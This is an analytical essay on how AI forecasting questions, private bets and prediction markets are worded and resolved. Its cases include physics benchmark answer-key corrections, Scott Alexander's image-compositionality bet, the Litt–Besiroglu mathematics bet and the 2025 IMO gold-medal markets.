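Chandra and colleagues asked experts for unpublished physics problems whose answers nobody could look up or easily guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who wrote those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

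If "several" means at least two, Astra's initial score was no higher than 47 out of 50, or 94%. A question with a threshold of 95% would have resolved No on the first marking and Yes on the second, although Astra's answers were the same. The criterion could mean the first published score or the score against the correct answers. Kalshi faced the same choice in its Oscars market and kept the first number. For a benchmark, the corrected score seems much closer to the spirit of the question, but a market that has already paid out may not be able to use it.

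Corrections to an answer key can also favour particular systems. If experts recheck the key only where the best agent disagrees with it, the agent's score can rise but not fall. The experts would miss any question where the agent gave the same wrong answer as the key. Such matches are unlikely when the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, but quite possible on a multiple-choice test.

Some disputed answers are correct under one convention and wrong under another. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and they accepted the choices they had seen the agents make. This was reasonable, but an agent that later makes a different, equally defensible choice could still be marked wrong.

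### What better drafting can fix

Question writers can settle most of this in advance. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos*, a market on a new model's score on Arena's coding leaderboard, specifies the column, the style setting and the time of the check, which is noon on the day after the model first appears. It uses the displayed score even if an unrounded one exists elsewhere. A "substantially similar" variant without "Mythos" in its name also counts, but only if Anthropic, the developer, officially and unambiguously identifies it as one, so the resolver mostly has to read Anthropic's announcement rather than judge the similarity.

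Specifying a benchmark version prevents a new set of tasks from changing the question, but people may stop running the old version, which was a worry with the original OSWorld. A Manifold market on when a model would reach 95% on OSWorld-Verified resolves N/A if the benchmark is "substantially modified". Epoch AI found that the developers had already changed about 10% of the instructions since the Verified release, and that about 10% of tasks still had serious errors. A system that completed every sound task and failed every faulty one would score about 90%. It could reach 95% only if some of the faulty tasks were repaired, and enough repairs might count as a substantial modification.

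Naming the evaluator in a question prevents disputes over which of two published scores counts, but that evaluator still has to publish a score. METR doesn't promise to test every model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without estimates included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The AI Digest survey resolved its question on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, with a score for Gemini 3 Pro that covered only five of them. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anybody had tested them. As with the Turing tests, forecasters have to predict the evaluator's schedule as well as the models' performance.

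Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* may resolve N/A if METR stops publishing a headline result and its new tests are too different to compare. A trader there quoted an informal poll of 10 to 12 METR staff, who on average gave about a 60% chance that a question about the horizon at the end of 2026 would resolve unambiguously.

A limit on attempts works best if it counts the answers submitted for grading. "One submitted answer per task" would have allowed the OSWorld agent with ten branches and excluded PASS@k, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as an attempt inside the system. This limit wouldn't stop a developer from repeating the whole test and publishing the best run, so the criteria also need a rule about repeated runs. A separate limit on compute can restrict how many branches a system explores.

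Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, another question copied from AI Digest, has an unusually detailed rule for that limit. Suppose four tasks would cost $10, $20, $30 and $40 if people did them, and an AI solves two. The AI's budget is the cost of the two cheapest tasks, $10 and $20, plus $20 for each of the two tasks it failed, for a total of $70. This calculation is exact, but it relies on estimates of the human costs. METR's analysis suggests that only about 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length.

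The question also allows METR to replace its tasks with a "clear successor with comparable difficulty", and it gives Lifland the final judgement. Some successors will be borderline cases of "comparable", but deleting the phrase could leave the question without a resolution source, as with the Loebner clause.

A question can specify every detail of a measurement and still describe the system being measured vaguely. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* gives the length and success rate in its title, but it is about a "Claude Opus 4 scale model", which is vague unless the criteria define "scale".

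### Whether the score measures the right thing

Even a score that nobody can dispute may not measure what the question's author cared about. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Just over half of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

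The review's categories involve judgement too. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, though reviewers can probably judge whether a paper uses statistics more easily than whether a definition is contested.

OSWorld tests how well AI models use computers. Epoch AI found that a model could complete about 15% of its tasks with only typed commands, and could replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%. A model might therefore reach a threshold by getting better at programming, although people tend to imagine "computer use" as clicking through menus. The improvement would be real, and the tasks are realistic, but the score would be weaker evidence than it appears that AI could operate unfamiliar office software.

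In physics, a question writer could have replaced "When will AI be as good as a theoretical physicist?" with "When will an AI system score at least 95% on TheoPhysEval?" Astra's result would have settled the second question in October 2026. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents match world experts at concrete calculations, but they think people are still needed to choose interesting problems and change direction when a problem proves too hard. They base that last judgement on experience and conversations and say they can't quantify it. But it shows how someone could accept the score and still disagree about the first question.

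METR's horizon is easy to misread in the same way. It measures task difficulty by human working time, not how long an AI can work alone, and the tasks are mostly in software. For computer tasks that depend on vision, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Very long horizons are also ambiguous. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job independently. A METR researcher says "there is no right answer", because none of the current tasks involves repeated interaction with a person.

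## Private bets: rating panels, named judges and early concessions

The criteria of a private bet only have to satisfy the two people who made it. If they agree on who won, nobody else needs to interpret the wording, and if they disagree, they can ask a judge they both trust.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI image models would soon master compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 had just come out. When people asked it for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems. Vitor thought these failures showed that the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building AI in general.

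Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image model either of them could get access to:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth;
- in oils, a man in a factory "looking at a cat wearing a top hat";
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama "with a bell on its tail";
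- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox in lipstick;
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten had the scene "correct in every particular". He could choose the model. If he and Vitor disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would judge.

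### A victory claimed after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right and a third only in its eleventh image, which the limit of ten clearly excluded.

Imagen would not generate images of people, so Alexander replaced them with robots. In 2025 he wrote that the bettors had agreed to this, but in 2022 he described it as a demand that wasn't in the original bet. The change made "farmer" harder to apply, because robot farmers have no standard look. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat. He had been stricter with DALL·E 2, rejecting its farmer because it stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it.

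Vitor did not concede. Edwin Chen then offered a third opinion. He ran Surge AI, which pays people to rate the output of AI models, and ten of its raters judged each image. They gave one cat image nine votes and two others seven each, while the best llama image got five. None of the raters thought the fox had lipstick or that any robot looked like a farmer.

| Prompt | Imagen, by Alexander (2022) | Imagen, panel's votes for the best image (2022) | DALL·E 3, images that passed (2024) | GPT-4o, by Alexander and Gwern (2025) |
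|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | No | Failed | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Llama | Yes | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Fox | No | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | Failed | 2 of 10 | Yes |

Seven votes out of ten is weak agreement, because two of those raters picked at random agree only 53% of the time, about as often as if each had tossed a coin. The figure is 80% for the image with nine votes and 44% for the llama.

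Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt clearly met the terms and that the llama prompt was arguable. The split over the llama did not change the result, because without the farmer prompt Alexander could count at most two. He withdrew his claim in a notice reproduced on the wiki page *Edwin Chen* and added it to his blog's list of mistakes.

Chen tested two newer models in January 2024, this time with five raters. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen (2024) reported that DALL·E 3 satisfied two prompts and Midjourney none, with no acceptable picture in 50. (The table's figures for DALL·E 3 count images, not votes.) Chen also looked back at the 2022 llamas and wrote that none of them had a bell on its tail, although half of his own panel had accepted one of them.

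### The words that split the raters

The grammar of "a cat wearing a top hat" was ambiguous. The man could be looking at a cat that wears a hat, or he could be wearing the hat while he looks at the cat. When Surge AI asked 20 raters to compare DALL·E with Imagen, one wrote that DALL·E was much better on the second reading and Imagen on the first. Writing "a cat that is wearing a top hat" would have removed the ambiguity without making any word more exact.

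"Red", by contrast, is vague. Raters in both years thought most of the basketballs looked more orange than red, and in 2024 they felt that even the red ones could have been redder. "Red" is also ambiguous when it describes a picture, because it can refer to the colour on the screen or to the colour of the ball in the scene, and the two differ if the light in the scene is yellow. Gwern, who judged the bet in 2025, relied on this difference and was willing to call GPT-4o's ball red "because of the overall yellow tint". Gwern thus chose a meaning for "red" but didn't specify how red a ball has to be.

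Measuring the colour doesn't help much unless somebody has set a threshold first. Alexander had also posted a harder picture, of a fox with a red basketball, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten sampled its pixels and concluded that the ball was quite red. The ratio of red to green was about 1.5 for the colour of an orange, 2.5 for the fox's head and 5 for the ball. Another reader thought even the standard colour of a basketball could reasonably count as red, and measuring the ball couldn't prove that reader wrong.

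Raters disagreed about the llama for several reasons. Some didn't think the globe near its tail was a bell, and some couldn't tell whether it hung from the llama or the robot was holding it. They could have walked round a real llama to check, but there is nothing behind a generated picture, so if the pixels don't show what the globe hangs from, there is nothing more to find out. The dispute over the fox's lipstick, by contrast, was partly about missing evidence, because Surge AI thought that Alexander might have a sharper copy of the image in which the lipstick was visible.

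The panel's answers also depended on whether the raters knew the prompt. Surge AI showed some of them an Imagen picture of the cat without the prompt and asked them to guess it. None mentioned a factory, and they placed the scene on a stage or a countertop. Yet raters who knew the prompt accepted a cat image by nine votes to one. "Correct in every particular" could mean that someone who has read the description can find everything in the picture, or that someone who hasn't would see it there. The second test is much harder to pass, and the bet's terms didn't specify which one applied.

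A commenter under a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had assumed that the details had to be right "and unambiguously so". By that standard the llama would have failed, since an image that half the panel rejects is not unambiguously right. The cat would have been harder to judge, because it is unclear whether nine votes out of ten, or seven, are enough for "unambiguously". This is higher-order vagueness in the strict sense, as with "arguably" in the weak AGI question. A pass mark of eight votes would have removed it for the purposes of the bet.

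### Ten attempts

The limit of ten images was exact, but it strongly favoured Alexander. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any one image right. The chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of satisfying three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. With a single image per prompt, the same model would win less than 1% of the time. (Both figures assume that the images succeed or fail independently and that the prompts are equally hard.)

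One reader pointed out that Alexander needed only about three good images in 50, or 6%, as long as each came from a different prompt. Shortly after making the bet, Vitor wrote that taking only the best sample made the AI's job too easy, but wouldn't withdraw over it. The OSWorld question ruled out the same advantage by excluding PASS@k, though in this bet people did the grading.

Taking the best of ten also gives the judge more borderline cases. A weak model that draws one llama will probably put the bell around its neck, which clearly fails. If it draws ten, one may have something round near the tail, and the model's supporters will submit that one. The requirement that every detail be correct worked against the model, which may be why the terms looked fair to both bettors at the time.

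### "To Edwin Chen's satisfaction"

After the retraction, forecasters could bet on whether Alexander would win early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) opened that December, with "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" added to its title. Its 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the answer was No. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets had put the chance at 62%, and traders reacted angrily to Chen's verdict.

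Naming Chen as the judge made the question much easier to settle. The answer depended only on whether he was satisfied, so nobody else had to decide how red a red basketball is, and complaints that he was too strict were not grounds for changing the answer. But forecasters also had to predict how he would decide, as with the AGI questions that rely on administrators' opinions, and whether he would test the right models at all. A forecaster who saw a 95% chance that a good enough model would exist and, if it did, a 95% chance that Chen would test and accept it would have arrived at about 90%.

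They did have evidence about the second part, because Surge AI had published its raters' objections three months before the question opened. The objections showed that raters might reject an image with the globe near the tail, and that a little hat wasn't enough for them to count a figure as a farmer.

Chen's strictness contributed less to the failure than the angry traders thought. In ten attempts at each prompt, DALL·E 3 never put the key in the raven's mouth or the bell anywhere near the llama's tail, so even a lenient judge could not have passed those prompts. The fox prompt came closer. In one image the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but it had something in its mouth that might have been a cherry or a tongue. Chen showed both images to professional image-prompt writers without telling them the prompt, and none of the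 descriptions he printed had the astronaut holding a fox in lipstick. If Chen had stretched "holding" to cover a fox floating within reach, Alexander would have had his third prompt and the Metaculus question would have resolved Yes, but Alexander himself didn't think the astronaut was "exactly holding it".

A named judge can also stop replying. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* presented fairly convincing pictures from Imagen 3, a newer Google model, though its author worried that Chen, "a very strict grader", might not find the basketball red enough. Alexander judged that the model had succeeded on three of the five prompts, which would have won him the bet. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no reply, and decided to wait for the deadline.

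On 1 June 2025, a reader generated the images with GPT-4o. Alexander scored them five out of five, all on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The ball was still arguably orange, but the model did well enough on the other images that Alexander would have won however that one was judged.

### Marcus's objection

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that it showed much. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he calls the argument a motte and bailey, meaning that Alexander proved a modest claim (that a model can now draw these five scenes) and then behaved as if he had proved a bolder one (that AI has mastered compositionality).

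Marcus had two main reasons. First, the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, perhaps with extra examples built around them. Second, new prompts still produced failures. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such counterexamples in under an hour.

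Alexander was careful about this in 2022, when he wrote that he was not claiming Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality". His 2025 post was less careful, and opened by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". But he also reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite get one of his own requests right, a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. He argued that what we call real understanding is pattern matching at sufficient depth, so a model that fails on longer prompts can still be making progress toward it. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, somebody who was apparently Alexander added that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. If so, contamination can't explain much of the result.

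Marcus seems right that five scenes can't establish mastery, and Vitor never thought they could. Vitor wrote in 2022 that a bet like this was "obviously not meant to settle the question scientifically" but was useful because it made people state their intuitions in a form that could turn out false. The bet worked by that standard, because Vitor had expected the problem to need a new kind of AI, and three years of fairly ordinary progress were enough for these prompts.

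The bettors could have reduced the risk of contamination by having Gwern write new prompts on the day, as a reader suggested. With the fixed prompts, everyone knew exactly what would count, including anyone who wanted to train a model to pass. But the reader wanted the new prompts to be of "comparable complexity", which is vague in a way the original prompts were not. Marcus's offer of a new bet is also vague. He predicted that counterexamples would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027, and without a limit on who looks and for how long, two honest people could disagree about whether he was right.

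### Litt and Besiroglu

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, about whether AI would be able to write first-rate mathematics papers by 2030. Litt put up $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he would break even if he was right 75% of the time.

They worked out the terms on social media, and the published versions differ. Besiroglu's Manifold market on the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), requires number theory papers at the level that *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI must work autonomously, without detailed guidance, and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. In a February 2026 statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt compared the AI's work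 with "the best few papers published in 2025" and its cost with that of human experts. One trader estimated that *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so a typical one may be well short of the year's best few.

Both versions leave the decision to Litt, who had money on No. This conflict of interest would be serious if he resolved doubts in his own favour, but he told traders on Besiroglu's market that he meant to give Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear. Like the default verdicts discussed earlier, this is a sensible rule for a judge with a stake, but he still has to decide when a situation is unclear.

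Litt didn't know how the bet should resolve if AI could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. By August 2026 this had more or less happened. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he had imagined an AI that could produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, which turned out to be "definitely not true". The models' high-quality work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. A person who can write an *Annals* paper usually has a broad set of skills, so there had been little reason to say whether the bet was about the paper or the skills.

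On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results on long-standing open problems. Within days, Litt conceded a bet that had more than three years left to run. He said the event itself "still has not happened", but he expected it very soon.

### What a concession settles

Litt's concession settled who owed whom $750 without a ruling on "autonomously", the level of an *Annals* paper, or what to do about uneven ability. The advantage of conceding is that two bettors can leave all their borderline cases undecided if one of them is willing to pay. Long Bets relies on the same principle, and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet could end that way too.

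Someone who concedes a bet early is making a forecast about AI that they have a reason to resist. This makes a concession more credible than a claim of victory, such as Alexander's in 2022, but the conceder may not be certain. If Litt thought he had a 5% chance of winning, he would have gained only about $50 on average by waiting until 2030 instead of paying at once, and conceding spared him from having to judge the bet.

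Besiroglu had already seen someone on his own side of a bet concede early. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that he and Matthew Barnett had offered even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026. Barnett conceded before he thought he had lost, because he expected any win to rest on a technicality, but he didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same. A bettor can therefore concede on the spirit of a bet that he might still win on its wording, without binding a partner on the same side.

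An early concession binds strangers even less. People who had bet on Besiroglu's market, which stood at 63% in April 2026, had no part in Litt's decision to concede. The market depends on his judgment, and in August he judged that the event had not happened yet. Paying out Yes because he had conceded would have treated his expectation as the event itself. With the market left open, somebody might still have to interpret the wording, which he had avoided doing by conceding.

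Litt took the question to be about a repeatable ability, but he gave the traders one supposedly easy case, saying they should expect a Yes if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the communities around the proof checker Lean have verified the proof. The theorem is certainly impressive enough, but an AI and a mathematician proved it together, and whether the AI did so "autonomously" depends on how much of the direction came from Alpöge.

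## Public markets on the same event: Olympiad gold and Navier–Stokes

A private bet usually has one set of rules, but several public markets can cover the same event under different rules. In July 2025, at least six markets covered whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and they did not all resolve the same way. Everybody had the same facts, so the differences must have come from the wording, the named sources or the resolvers.

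The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students, with two sessions of four and a half hours, each containing three problems worth seven points each. In 2025, gold required 35 of the 42 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored exactly 35. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Olympiad coordinators graded Google's proofs and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs independently and finalized each score once they agreed. Neither model was an official contestant, and Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) calls the medals unofficial.

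Manifold hosted four of the markets: *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) and *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. The other two, Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* and a Polymarket market with $1 million in trading, used real money. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, lists the Polymarket market's rules and trades.

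| Market | Main condition besides gold | Recorded price or resolution | Did either company's result qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, any Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledges success | 45% in July 2025, then Yes | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 Olympiad | Reliable report by 20 August, human time limits, no internet | 52% at one point | Yes |
| Manifold, accessible model | Outsiders could run the model before the contest | No, on 29 July | No |
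| Manifold, published model | Model released, or described in detail, before the contest | 5% after the results | No |
| Struct's record of Polymarket | IMO Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize as sources | Yes at 0.1¢ in the last trades | Only if the sources don't define the event |
| Kalshi | Verification from the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | About 30¢ in spring 2025 | Only if the verifiers confirmed it |

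The companies' different grading arrangements didn't matter, but only because Google had official graders. OpenAI's five solved problems gave it exactly the 35 points needed for gold, so losing one point would have meant silver. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) thought that fairer judges might have taken off enough points to lower the medal. Before the contest, Paul Christiano, one of the two men named in the largest Manifold market, had written that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked "defensible", and that he didn't want to quibble over six points versus seven, which would have been the difference between silver and gold for OpenAI. "Defensible" is vague, but nobody needed to apply it once coordinators had given Google full marks on five problems.

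### Yudkowsky, Christiano and "built before the IMO"

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16% that an AI "built before the IMO" would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

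Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%, so a win would be log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit, of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI won, the evidence in Christiano's favour would be log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The Manifold market was to resolve Yes if *either* man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader objected that this favoured Yes, since No required both men to deny it. The trader imagined a company announcing in December 2025 that its model had won gold on the July problems, after supposedly filtering them out of its training data. The trader thought the correct answer would then be No, but was less than 20% sure that both men would give it. On that estimate, the market would resolve wrongly more than 80% of the time in such a case. This objection does not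 depend on a vague word. A rule requiring both men to acknowledge success would have favoured No.

In early 2025, traders on Manifold disagreed about what "built before the IMO" allowed. One wanted somebody to test OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems, and thought a gold score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen them. Another, who had just bought 10,000 units of No, replied that o3-mini had plainly not been built before the 2024 contest. The second trader was right about the wording. But the condition was presumably there to stop a model from memorising the answers, and a model built after the contest might still not have seen them, so the first trader had a reasonable point.

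Christiano settled this in a short reply, saying that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question about the equivalent contest in informatics, resolved to 3 February 2025. That contest takes place in summer, so the date must come from a result on an earlier year's problems, which Christiano had ruled out.

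Before the 2025 contest, Christiano also posted a much longer clarification on Manifold. An AI would count as built before the IMO if its software had been written, the computers to run it physically existed, and somebody had chosen the software and settings for the attempt. The company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, make a hundred full attempts and report the best, or define a hundred systems and report whichever won. It could split its computing among a hundred approaches, as long as everything finished within the time limit and an automatic rule picked the answer.

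"Built" needed this explanation, though it had seemed clear in 2022, because an AI company can finish the parts of a system at different times, and the last part after reading the exam. Christiano's definition still left some uncertainty about what counts as an adjustment, so he would give the company the benefit of the doubt if the attempt came less than a week after the contest and nothing clearly indicated an adjustment. After a longer delay, he would start to withdraw it. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google on 21 July, within a week of the first exam session on 15 July.

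Christiano also specified how he would apply the time limit if a company reported only how long its AI had spent on the problems it solved. He would assume that the AI divided the rest of the session equally among the unsolved problems. If it solved Problem 4 almost instantly, it would have 4.5 hours for the other two, or 2 hours 15 minutes each. A solution to one of them would then count if it took two hours but not if it took three. He doubted that this would come up, and it apparently didn't, because both companies reported staying within the students' limits.

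In comments quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why such details matter. He described ways a team leader could help students without writing their proofs. The leader could give them several days per problem, rewrite the problems in an easier form, let them work together, or submit only the best of six answers. A team that did badly could also withdraw quietly. Students who might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably get gold under some of these. Christiano's rules deal with the extra time, the rewriting and the repeated attempts, but they deliberately allow an AI to work on many approaches in parallel. Any number of companies can also try and stay silent if they fail. So "gold under the same conditions as people" and "gold under Christiano's conditions" were slightly different achievements, though both were exact enough to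 judge.

The two men had also left a bigger difference unresolved. Yudkowsky had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might include a model built in the autumn and tested on the July problems. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, it would be "not crazy", and that "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given that version 10% instead of 8%, so a misunderstanding that could have decided the market would have changed his forecast by only about two percentage points.

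The results came early enough for both versions. The Manifold price was about 40% before OpenAI's announcement and rose to 93% afterwards. One commenter under Christiano's post initially doubted that the result met the bet's standards. According to a later comment, the market resolved Yes, "with Paul confirming".

### The hardest problem and the easiest route to gold

Christiano made a second forecast about the same contests, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve "the single hardest problem". He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam but thought it better to commit to a procedure. He would count Problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics; in either case, he would count Problem 3. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so the rule selected it, and neither company's model solved it. The two forecasts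 had nearly the same conditions but resolved in opposite ways on the same exam, and neither needed a judgement call.

The procedure removed the vagueness of "hardest", but commenters under Christiano's post pointed out that a problem could be hard for students and easy for machines. They noted that Problem 3 in 2005 has a one-line proof if the software includes a suitable routine for sums of squares. Christiano conceded this and said he would accept losing credibility over such a problem, though he would regard it as a technicality. Asking experts to choose the problem that looked hardest for a machine would have been closer to what he meant, but the choice would have depended on which experts were asked.

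Gold is also an odd measure of machine ability because, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) points out, the score it requires depends only on how the human contestants do. Google's 2024 system scored 28 points, enough for silver that year, although it took longer than the students had. Christiano had thought that the most likely way for an AI to win gold was for 28 points or fewer to be enough that year. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems AI solved in 2025 were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A forecaster who knew exactly how good the models were could still have been wrong about the medal, because it depended on which problems the organisers chose.

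### Models that outsiders could use

The Manifold market on "publicly accessible" models resolved No ten days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said its model was experimental and that it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Google intended to give a version of its model to trusted testers first and paying subscribers later. The No was consistent with the Yes on the larger market because the two questions were plainly different, and anybody who read both sets of rules could have expected different answers.

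The condition was fairly lenient. At least some people unconnected with the developer had to be able to run the model. The market's author meant access by outside safety testers to count, but not tools that only Google's staff could use. The aim was to limit how much information about the exam could reach the model. The author had considered asking instead whether the solutions were generated on 16 and 17 July, but found that less elegant, although it would have been easier to check and closer to the stated purpose.

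The only real dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model available before the contest. Within days of the exam, researchers outside Google reported that it could solve five of the six problems with scaffolding, meaning software that makes the model draft and check its answers in several steps. They had also given it small hints on two problems. One trader on Manifold asked whether this should count and suggested waiting for others to try clever prompts. The market's author refused, citing tests by the evaluation project MathArena in which no accessible model came close to gold, and added that a prompt containing the solutions could make a model solve all six problems.

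Telling a model to "think carefully" is clearly acceptable, giving it a full solution is clearly not, and advice such as "try induction" falls in between. That advice is more acceptable in a general list of tips, like the one Google gave its own model, than as a hint for Problem 1 from someone who has seen the answer. These cases form a sorites series, and the rules did not specify where help becomes too much.

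The author proposed a good test after the market resolved. If somebody found a prompting strategy that took an older model to gold on the 2025 problems, and the same strategy took that model to gold or close to it in 2026, the author would admit an error and refund every Yes bettor twice the lost winnings. A method that also works on unseen problems can't depend on leaked solutions. The test replaces a judgement about how much help is fair with an experiment that anybody can run, but it takes a year, so the market had to resolve without it.

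On Manifold's market for models "published" before the contest, traders argued about a different aspect of the same experiment. The model had come out in time, but the scaffolding hadn't. One trader, who admitted to having a stake in the answer, thought this should disqualify the whole system. "AI model" could mean the underlying model or everything needed to reproduce the result. Both readings are reasonably clear, and the market's author could have chosen between them in a sentence. The hints and the lack of any stated time limit were separate reasons for doubt. The market's 5% price suggests that traders didn't expect the author to interpret the criteria generously.

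Metaculus had two further versions of the question in March 2025. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had 284 forecasters and a median of 2026. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) had 21 forecasters and a median of December 2025. Under Google's planned release, one model could have counted as accessible when testers received it and as publicly available when subscribers did, without ever becoming open-source. Each of these terms is slightly vague, but the differences between them are much larger than the vagueness of any one term.

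### Who certifies the gold medal

Polymarket's 2025 market was the largest of the real-money markets, with 929 traders. Under its rules, it would resolve Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the IMO by the end of the year, and otherwise No. The rules also named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, and the market would resolve Yes if either demonstrated that an AI had "won the challenge/prize". In the last trades recorded by Struct, No cost 99.9 cents, although Google's model had an officially confirmed gold score.

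Neither source was created to track AI companies' results at the Olympiad. The Grand Challenge was a proposal for an AI that could win gold, and it required developers to open-source the system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that this condition was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a Yes even if the capability existed. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, reserves its $5 million grand prize for the first AI to enter an AIMO-approved competition and perform at gold standard. It runs independently of the IMO and the Grand Challenge, and its stated goal is a publicly shared model. Google and OpenAI had kept their models private, so neither could have won.

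If the sources only supplied evidence about the event in the first sentence, a resolver could have argued that the IMO president's confirmation was better evidence and resolved Yes. If they defined the event, the answer was No, since nobody had won the challenge or the prize. The rules support the second reading somewhat better, because they describe a source showing that an AI has won "the challenge/prize", not that it has reached a certain score. A third, very literal reading would require an AI to receive an actual medal. Only students can enter the contest, so the market could hardly have resolved Yes on that reading, and it is hard to believe anyone intended it.

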